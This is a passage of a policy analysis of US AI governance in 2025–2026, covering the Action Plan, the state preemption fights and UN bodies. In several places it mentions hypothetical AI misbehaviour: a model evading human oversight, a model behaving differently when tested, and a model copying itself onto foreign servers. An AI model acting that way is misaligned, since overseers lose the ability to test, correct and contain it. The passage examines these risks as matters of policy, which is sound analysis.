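The best evidence of what officials assumed about control is the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. In it, the administration admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025). In response, it proposed a research program on interpretability (finding out why a model produces what it does), ways to control models, and robustness against attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work on it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for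 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. *AI Action Plan*, an encyclopedia article on the strategy, lists this program as the strategy's provision for safety research.

A government that admits it does not understand a technology but speeds up its development anyway presumably expects research to keep pace. It might also doubt this but fear China more. The plan is therefore evidence, but not proof, that officials believed the problems could be fixed.

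There is a commercial case for the assumption. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for more interpretability research, cites a bipartisan national commission's 2021 warning that systems people see as unreliable will "stall out," because leaders will not adopt them and operators will not trust them. Companies that want to sell AI have their own reasons to make it controllable. That incentive should work for failures that customers can see. It does much less about a system that behaves well in every test and demonstration but differently once it has more freedom, because customers would still buy it.

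Opinions of the plan did not always match people's views on regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, usually among the administration's sharper critics on AI risk, wrote in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* that the proposals were "far superior to the rhetoric." *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that mostly favors free markets, put interpretability and model behavior among the plan's "high-stakes gaps." In a collection of comments from Brookings, Raj Korpan pointed out that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation while relying on it for the research. His objection is hard to answer on the administration's own terms, because a plan that counts on research to fix problems with AI has to fund that research.

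### The rival argument

If officials' real reason for not restricting AI was that restraint would give China the lead, they did not need any of these beliefs about control. That argument applies whatever the risks of AI itself. Vance only hinted at it in Paris, where he warned countries against partnering with "authoritarian regimes" that export cheap, subsidized technology, but did not name China.

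In an interview recorded in Rome the day after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV, Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed "to be getting out of control in some way," short of the ultimate science-fiction scenario. Vance replied that he did not know. If the United States paused and the People's Republic of China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI."

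In a 2025 podcast interview, Vance treated loss of control over AI as a serious question. He did not say that it wouldn't happen or that engineers would fix it. He also said that he had read the paper by the podcast's previous guest. Rodriguez and Cox identify him as a reader of *AI 2027*, which ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. He doubted whether the United States could accept the consequences of stopping.

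Vance feared that Americans could end up living under AI that serves Beijing, which assumes that Beijing can make its AI do what it wants. If neither country could control its AI, winning the race would not bring that power and would be worth much less, so the case for racing is strongest when AI is both powerful and controllable. Someone who thinks that any very powerful AI might escape control can still believe that an American pause would be useless, because China would build the same thing.

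On other occasions Vance sounded surer. According to Blaze News, he told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that Americans did not want to arrive on a future battlefield with muskets while the Chinese had M-16s, and that the policy was "full pedal to the metal." The comparison assumes that AI, like a rifle, does what its owner wants. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks was treating criticism of the administration's deregulatory approach, including calls for better safety infrastructure, as a willful abandonment of the race. That is a much stronger claim than Vance's "I don't know," and Vance had left room for a pause if China joined in.

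R Street added a moral concern to the argument. It wrote that if regulation holds back Western companies, autocratic governments will take their place, harming free speech, privacy and civil rights as well as American profits. This is the rival argument's best point, because people who care about those values do have reason to care which country's systems the world uses. But it doesn't show how much a given safety rule would slow American companies down.

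Critics question whether there is a race of the kind Vance described, and whether China would refuse to stop. On the first point, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (Douthat 2026) that the two countries have very different goals for AI. On the second, Kokotajlo's team later published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which Washington and Beijing agree to ban runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent on making it safe. Such an agreement would resolve Vance's worry if verification worked.

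At the Paris summit, China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said Beijing wanted to help set global AI rules. Fortune (2025) reported this alongside Chinese complaints about Western limits on access to AI, so the offer may have been mostly an attempt to gain influence. Vance told Douthat he did not know what China would do, and did not say whether the administration had tried to find out.

### The incumbent argument

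Vance told his Paris audience that those "most aggressively demanding" regulation were very often the companies that already led the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He stated this argument, that large companies seek safety rules to keep out competitors, more fully than any other in the speech.

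Regulation can favor large companies because complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. A license that requires $10 million of legal and testing work would be a minor expense for a company worth hundreds of billions, but it would put a startup out of business. Vance promised not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students," and to keep large and small developers on a level playing field.

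The argument works whether or not people can control AI, since companies can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so it cannot show that the danger is imaginary. It gives people reason to discount what AI companies say about risk, which means they must look for evidence elsewhere. Brundage thought there was plenty of it. He shared the worry about industry influence, and had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. He pointed to the International AI Safety Report, which he considered well protected from the industry. He also observed that company leaders kept warning about the risks even though they had little to gain from doing so under this administration.

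A rule's effect on competition depends largely on whom it covers. The Commerce Department had expected Biden's reporting rule to apply to at most fifteen companies, all training models at a scale no graduate student could afford. Such a rule burdens incumbents and spares their smaller rivals, but a general licensing system could easily favor the incumbents.

The argument came back in September 2026, when the incumbents asked for more than they had before. On September 12 Amodei wrote that humanity might lose control of AI and that developers should slow down. He proposed independent oversight of model development, industry-wide regulation and an international agreement. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed, according to *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

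TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that Vance found it strange that so many leading companies were begging for regulation. He compared their request to a "Trojan horse," according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that he still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that dealt with the risks and kept the country ahead of China.

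His suspicion had some basis, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would help the leading companies keep their lead. But these companies also know the most about the systems, and Amodei was asking for outsiders to inspect his own company's systems. Their agreement could mean that they were acting as a cartel, or that their engineers had all seen the same problem.

Two weeks later, according to 新浪财经's Chinese summary *万斯谈AI* (2026), Vance said that companies must take responsibility for the safety of their products. He said they could not announce that they had built something terrifying and then ask the government to regulate it. It is fair to expect companies to answer for what they sell, but it is odd to leave safety mainly to them if their motives are as doubtful as Vance suggested.

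Sacks had made a related complaint in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't show whether AI would be one of them.

### National sovereignty

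Vance also objected to other governments regulating American companies. He said in Paris that reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology firms troubled the administration, and that America "cannot and will not accept that." In its account of the summit, the University of Arizona interpreted this as firm opposition to external regulation of American AI.

A general rejection of global AI governance can only be inferred from Vance's speech, because he also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and said that America wanted to work with other countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the rejection explicit at the United Nations in September 2025.

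The sovereignty argument is about who should decide, and has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. A government could accept it and still impose strict limits at home. American voters can remove officials who regulate badly but can't remove the European Commission, which is a serious reason to keep decisions in Washington. The argument is weakest when applied to loss of control. If a model trained in California copied itself onto servers in other countries, those countries would bear some of the harm and would have a fair claim to a say in how the developer tested it.

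### Reading the silence about loss of control

Officials who say nothing about loss of control may believe that people will keep control of AI, doubt that AI powerful enough to escape control is near, or take the risk seriously but distrust international bodies too much to raise it there. An official with any of these views would have given much the same speech in Paris.

The statements that followed give some support to all three. Sacks doubted that superintelligence was near. A speaker in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) thought that the administration generally shared this doubt, that it saw AI as a "normal technology" with a lot of growth ahead, and that its members, as Republicans, opposed regulation anyway. But Vance's answer to Douthat suggests that he thought the risk was possible and saw no safe way to act on it alone. He sounded unsure again in May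 2026, when he praised the pope's encyclical on AI. "If we make it through this successfully," he said, according to Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*, it would be largely thanks to the moral leadership of the pope and the church.

Distrust of international bodies explains the silence in Paris better than the silence at home, where officials could have discussed the risk without giving the UN any new powers. The administration may also have had no single view. Vance and Sacks did not sound alike on the subject, and neither had the final say.

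The silence ended in September 2026, when Trump, after Amodei's warning, blamed unnamed "negative forces" for hyping things that were not going to happen. On September 30 IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reported that the vice president had dismissed fears of an AI that seizes nuclear weapons and unleashes killer robots, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Vance did warn that frontier models already posed serious cybersecurity risks. Trump's and Vance's statements were the clearest denials of loss of control that either man had given, but Vance's covered only the scenario from the films. The ministers at Seoul had worried about a less dramatic one, in which a model evades human oversight, and a government can rule out Skynet without having an answer to that.

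## How the position became policy inside the United States

Vance's speech in Paris had no legal force. The administration put the speech's ideas into practice through executive orders in January and December 2025, a new mandate for the government's AI testing body in June, and the AI Action Plan in July. These steps removed fewer rules than the language around them suggests, mainly because the federal government had hardly any rules on frontier AI to remove. State legislatures were writing more such rules, and the administration spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to override them.

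### The orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. It is item (ggg) on a long list in Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the federal code. Trump later credited the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days after Executive Order 14148.

The revocation ended Biden's requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the government. Biden had set no limit on what they could build, and the paperwork had been light, so the change relieved developers of little. It affected the government more, because officials now depended largely on what developers chose to share.

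Officials seem to have objected mostly to the regulation that reporting might lead to. The AI Action Plan said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." This worry is reasonable, because a government would need to know who was training large models before it could license them, though it would also need that information to find out that licenses were unnecessary.

The White House's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." In it, Trump told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they had finished. The reviewers therefore had to decide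 whether a measure obstructed American dominance, without having to consider what danger it addressed. The only fault in AI systems that Trump mentioned in the order was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas."

Much of the government's earlier AI policy survived. Agencies kept the powers that Congress had given them. Budget officials had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI, and they issued new ones, so agencies still had guidance. Trump kept a Biden order on AI infrastructure until July, and the AI Safety Institute kept its name until June.

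### A new name and mandate for the testing body

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

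This complaint fits the institute badly, because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Lutnick gave no example. He may have been thinking of NIST's guidance on misinformation and diversity, which the administration proposed to cut a few weeks later, or of voluntary standards that regulators might one day enforce.

CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept testing models. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. He also told it to examine rival countries' systems for back doors and to represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Foreign governments have less reason to trust CAISI's measurements of American models if it is also supposed to protect those models from foreign regulation.

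Lutnick wanted the tests to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." All three examples are forms of misuse, though "such as" allows for other risks. A small agency does need some way to avoid spending its time on speculative risks. But if CAISI works only on risks it can already demonstrate, it will get to the hardest control problems last. A tester can show fairly directly that a model writes working attack code, while a tendency to evade oversight may not show up in a test at all, particularly if the model behaves differently when tested.

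Safety-minded observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks mostly supports MacKenzie, since a model tested for help with biological weapons in 2024 could still go through much the same test in 2026. Carvao was closer on the purpose of the tests, because Lutnick's statement doesn't warn about dangers from the models themselves, as Britain's technology secretary continued to do when Britain renamed its own institute.

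### What the AI Action Plan did about regulation

Executive Order 14179 had called for a strategy within 180 days, and the White House published it as the AI Action Plan in July 2025. The introduction was signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It makes recommendations to federal agencies, so it changed no law by itself.

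The first recommendations are about removing "red tape and onerous regulation":

- the White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back;
- the budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI;
- agencies that fund AI projects would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if its rules might make the money less effective;
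- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would review investigations begun under Biden and try to change past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation."

Officials did not define "onerous." The only frontier AI measure they called onerous was Biden's order, which they had already revoked. They also wrote that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. Supporters and opponents of almost any state law could disagree about whether it fit that description, so the plan settled very little about which laws would survive.

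### How the plan treats control

A few pages later, the administration described the technology it wanted to speed up in terms many safety researchers would accept. Officials wrote that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes its behavior hard to predict. They concluded only that unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use for defense and other work "where lives are at stake," and that research breakthroughs would let the country make full use of it there.

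Officials presented poor understanding of AI systems as an obstacle to using them. Under the safety framing, it would also have been a reason to hold some systems back until people understood them better.

The plan proposed research as the remedy. Besides starting the DARPA program, the government would prioritize interpretability, control and robustness in its next research strategy. Several agencies would hold a hackathon for academics to test whether AI systems were transparent, secure and controllable by their users. The plan set no budget for this work and could not have done so, because Congress decides what agencies may spend.

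America's AI Action Plan discusses testing for national security risks near the end, in the part on diplomacy and security. The plan warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future," including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. One reason given was that the US leads in AI, so the dangers found in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. A British or Japanese official seeing the same results might be just as concerned about the American model itself.

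The administration did not say what would happen if a model did badly, and it recommended no threshold, no delay and no power to stop a release. It discussed release in a passage on whether developers should make their models' weights public, where it wrote that the decision was "fundamentally up to the developer" and encouraged companies to publish. Public weights help research on control, because academics can examine a model's internals and run experiments on it. But they also weaken control in a more basic way, because a developer that later finds a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies.

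By contrast, the plan's last recommendations, on biosecurity, called for a binding rule. Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, and the requirement would have "enforcement mechanisms" instead of "relying on voluntary attestation." The administration was therefore willing to impose binding rules to stop a malicious person from obtaining a pathogen, but it proposed no comparable rule for companies whose models could help such a person, or for models that might cause harm without a malicious user.

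This fits well with the assumption that AI is a tool. Controlling AI becomes a research task and a security concern, but never a reason to limit what a trusted American company builds.

There is a fair case for this approach. Officials who do not understand a system are unlikely to write good limits for it, and a threshold set too early may measure the wrong thing. Only research can eventually solve the problem, while limits mostly give researchers more time. The plan also proposes monitoring AI in critical infrastructure for shifts in performance and preparing incident response teams, which would help people notice and contain failures.

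The rest of the plan, however, gives research less time. Officials called for a "try-first" culture across American industry and wanted frontier language models available to every federal employee whose work could benefit from them. If adoption outpaces interpretability research, more people will depend on systems that nobody can explain. The plan makes sense if either the gradual-progress assumption or the repair assumption holds. Officials argued for neither assumption and proposed no slower course in case both were false.

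People who disagreed about regulation all found something to like in the plan. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, called it "quite strong" and praised it for removing roadblocks, in a set of reactions held by the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. The Business Roundtable, which lobbies for the heads of large companies, welcomed its proposals on infrastructure and permits. On the safety side, even Mowshowitz had liked the proposals. Each group could approve of its own part because the plan did not require a choice between them, which would arise only if a test found something alarming in a model that a company was ready to sell.

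### Two defeats in Congress

Federal deregulation did little for AI companies if the states regulated them instead. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. This was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but it included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

The Senate's version was milder. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the wording put $42 billion in broadband money at risk. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas over the final weekend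 but backed out before the vote.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the measure, along with groups including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, organized a letter against it, and parents whose children had died after being harmed online also lobbied senators, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

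The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz had been one of its main advocates, but he must have voted to remove it too, since Tillis cast the only vote to keep it. By then preemption had clearly lost, and few politicians wanted to go on record for it. Its opponents were also mostly worried about children, consumers and the rights of states, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators felt about losing control of AI.

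Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed again. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that it was not the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed both defeats on the lack of any meaningful federal standard. This seems right, because a governor who might trade state rules for national ones had nothing to gain by giving them up without a replacement. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that week that the White House had gone back to an executive order it had floated in November.

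### The December order against state laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He complained that fifty sets of state rules made compliance hard, "particularly for start-ups." He also complained that states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

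A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Trump therefore directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

- the Justice Department would set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department would publish a list of onerous state laws within 90 days, and make those states ineligible for some of the remaining federal broadband money;
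- the FTC would explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs";
- the Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state ones;
- two White House advisers would draft a federal law to preempt state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

That draft was not supposed to preempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or state rules on the states' own use of AI, but Trump did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. He also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. State laws on frontier models mainly require disclosure, so the order could apply to them, although Trump's only example was about discrimination.

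The argument about startups applies poorly to those laws. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 overview from Addicting Info, describes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, as covering the largest developers. They must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California in effect made part of what companies had voluntarily promised at Seoul a legal duty. A company that makes the required disclosures may still build and release what it likes, so the law is not a binding restriction.

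Lawyers saw problems with the order from the start. The Institute for Law & AI expected the task force to argue mainly that state laws interfere with interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations already override them. The second argument is difficult to make when there is hardly any federal AI regulation, and the administration had weakened it by removing the federal rules.

The Justice Department created the task force in a memo of January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global. The Commerce Department's list and broadband conditions and the FTC's statement were all due on March 11, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that none had appeared. By then the White House had produced its proposal for Congress, a four-page document closer to a list of priorities than a bill. The White House was also calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills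 changed. These informal calls may have worked better than the order, but they did not create a national standard.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The first court case came on April 24, 2026, when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, objected to "woke DEI ideology" in AI products, and Sacks wrote that nobody should make models alter truthful output to satisfy diversity rules (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It did not raise the law's effects on other states in its complaint (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*), although the patchwork of state rules had been Trump's first argument for the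 order.

Colorado replaced the law in May with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027, and the litigation over what remains continues. In July the FTC proposed a statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Under the proposal, the commission would also pursue companies that secretly steer their models toward an ideological goal when users expect something else (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption*, 2026). In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

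Both lawsuits were about what AI systems produce, not frontier safety. The administration may object less to rules on catastrophic risk than to rules on bias. It may also have started with the cases it thought easiest to win, or most popular with its voters. The disclosure clause in the December order suggests that it may still act against frontier laws.

Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). They had dropped some broad bills, especially on bias, and moved to narrower ones on chatbots and children, AI in the workplace, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the largest developers, and Massachusetts legislators are negotiating one that could require independent evaluations. The administration's campaign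 may have helped defeat some of the broader bills, though governors who thought them too hard on the industry had been vetoing such measures anyway.

Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws now include federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Congress had still not overridden the state laws when Democrats won both chambers in November. They plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

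Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety rules, told Giella he hoped both parties would support an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Incident Reporting Act, and called frontier AI "increasingly harder to control." Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the likely veto because it could push Congress toward light rules that deal with the main concerns. Although Londono favors deregulation, he was now discussing which federal rules to pass, whereas the 2025 moratorium had offered none. If Trump and the new Congress cannot agree, the state laws will stay in force unless courts strike them down.

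## What the United States did in international bodies

While the administration was trying to override state AI laws, it was also trying to keep international bodies from gaining any say over AI. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the US opposed two new UN bodies. It continued to back some international statements after the Paris refusal, however. In the same period, it endorsed a summit declaration, recruited 34 countries to its own joint statement, and persuaded ministers from the whole G20 to accept principles it had proposed.

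### The United Nations in September 2025

The UN General Assembly created the two bodies on August 26, 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would bring together 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would be a regular meeting for governments to discuss the subject. Neither can make rules. The Assembly adopted the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote, although the United States could have demanded one. That same morning, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

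Four weeks later, Trump told the General Assembly that the US would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification ..." as quoted in Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025). This sounds like an exception to his government's general approach. The convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that its members comply, and Washington had opposed creating one for more than two decades. But Trump spent less than two minutes on the idea, and the White House did not publish a plan, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* (2025) pointed out.

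The proposal was an exception, at least in words, to the administration's dislike of international enforcement. It was consistent with the administration's position on AI, because it would use AI for inspections without making AI subject to them. It also fits well with the assumption that AI is a tool, since it treats people who want a pathogen as the danger and AI as a way to catch them. Still, a biological weapons program can look much like a vaccine laboratory. A president who thinks inspectors could check compliance with a treaty on biology has less reason to assume that nobody could check an agreement on AI.

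On September 24, the day after Trump's speech, the Security Council held a debate on AI. Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the International AI Safety Report, told the council that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions. He warned that people might one day irreversibly lose control of AI. He also asked for more work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements.

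Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set out the American position. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He called "so-called existential risk," social equity and "climate catastrophism" ideological fixations that endangered progress.

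Kratsios gave no reason to think the risk was unreal, and he did not respond to Bengio's remarks about instructions. He attributed the dangers he did name, such as weaker deterrence and tighter political control, to "improper use." He came close to stating the tool assumption explicitly when he described AI as "an extension of human ingenuity and capacities."

He said that broad overregulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest." This is a serious concern about any world body that could license AI, because it would be very powerful and authoritarian governments would help run it. Neither the panel nor the dialogue had that kind of power.

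The US was alone in pushing back against the dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Russia raised a similar objection to the forum, however. Its representative told the Security Council that he found it hard to see how AI in general fell within the Council's mandate. But in the same speech he warned that an AI race without enough attention to safety could threaten humanity's future, a view very different from Kratsios's.

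American officials stayed away when the UN launched the dialogue on September 25, though Microsoft and Meta took part. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported that no American officials spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event held alongside the General Assembly to discuss global "red lines" for AI.

This broke with policy under both Biden and Trump's first administration. As CSIS recounts, Washington endorsed the OECD's AI principles and welcomed the G20's non-binding ones in 2019, then helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. CSIS traces the change partly to competition with China. The AI Action Plan had said that international bodies promoted "burdensome regulations" and were increasingly open to Chinese influence, and it directed officials to counter that influence. CSIS thought Kratsios meant to shrink those bodies' role altogether rather than counter China by leading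 them.

### The vote on the scientific panel

By February 2026 the US was no longer willing to let the panel proceed unopposed, and its representative demanded a recorded vote on the 40 members the Secretary-General had proposed. The General Assembly approved the list on February 12 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the US in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote, based on the figures in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

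The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind." She called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." She said the UN should return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel reviews research and writes an annual report, and does not regulate anything. Its reports could make later regulation easier to argue for, as the UN climate panel's reports have done for climate policy, and that may have been the Americans' real concern. A stronger objection was to who sat on the panel. Ukraine abstained, saying that the Russian nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank, and the British representative asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements. The US did object to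 the panel "as currently constituted," but it spent most of its statement on whether the UN should do such work at all.

The panel presented its first report in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, at the dialogue's first full session. According to Brookings, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This warning directly challenges the assumption that AI progress will be gradual enough for governments to wait. The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence, so the panel has not so far done what the US accused it of.

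The United States took part in the Geneva dialogue at a low level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. CSIS had predicted that American opposition would make the dialogue much less relevant, since meaningful global governance is hard without the country that leads in AI. At a discussion Brookings held afterward, some participants saw the dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

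### The declaration the US did sign

Eight days after the vote on the panel, Kratsios addressed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris meeting. "As the Trump Administration has now said many times," he told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States endorsed the summit's declaration, which came out the next evening.

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers (90 countries, the EU and a UN agency for agricultural development), including the US and China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 88, so a few probably joined after the first announcement.

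The wording of the New Delhi declaration explains much of why the United States accepted it. In Paris, the Americans had reportedly disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and the references to the UN and international governance. The New Delhi declaration contains none of these. Its drafters used "voluntary" ten times and promised to respect national sovereignty. They did keep a section on energy efficiency, which suggests that Washington could accept environmental topics if the wording suited it.

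The declaration is also carefully worded about danger, and its body does not use the words "risk" or "safety". In the short section on security, the endorsers recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and say it remains important to understand "the potential security aspects" better.

So the US had not turned against every international statement on AI. But the drafters had removed both the vocabulary it disliked and nearly everything about severe risk, so the endorsement does not show which removal mattered more. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggested that the endorsement might be a sign of some openness to voluntary cooperation, even as the administration rejected binding rules and new institutions. That seems right but incomplete, because the Bletchley Declaration was also voluntary and the administration has not signed anything like it.

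### Kratsios's case for local governance

Michael Kratsios made the fullest American case against international governance in his New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He welcomed the shift from talking about safety to talking about impact but suspected it was mostly cosmetic. He said too many forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear," and named the UN dialogue as one of them.

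Kratsios warned that people could abandon AI as they had abandoned nuclear power, despite the abundance it offered. Fear and regulation did hold back nuclear energy in many countries, to their detriment. But António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had drawn the opposite lesson five months earlier, when he told the Security Council that nuclear arms control showed governments could agree on rules for dangerous technologies. Neither comparison settles much about AI. Kratsios's comparison works best if people understand AI as well as operators understand a power station, but the AI Action Plan had admitted that nobody understands frontier models that well.

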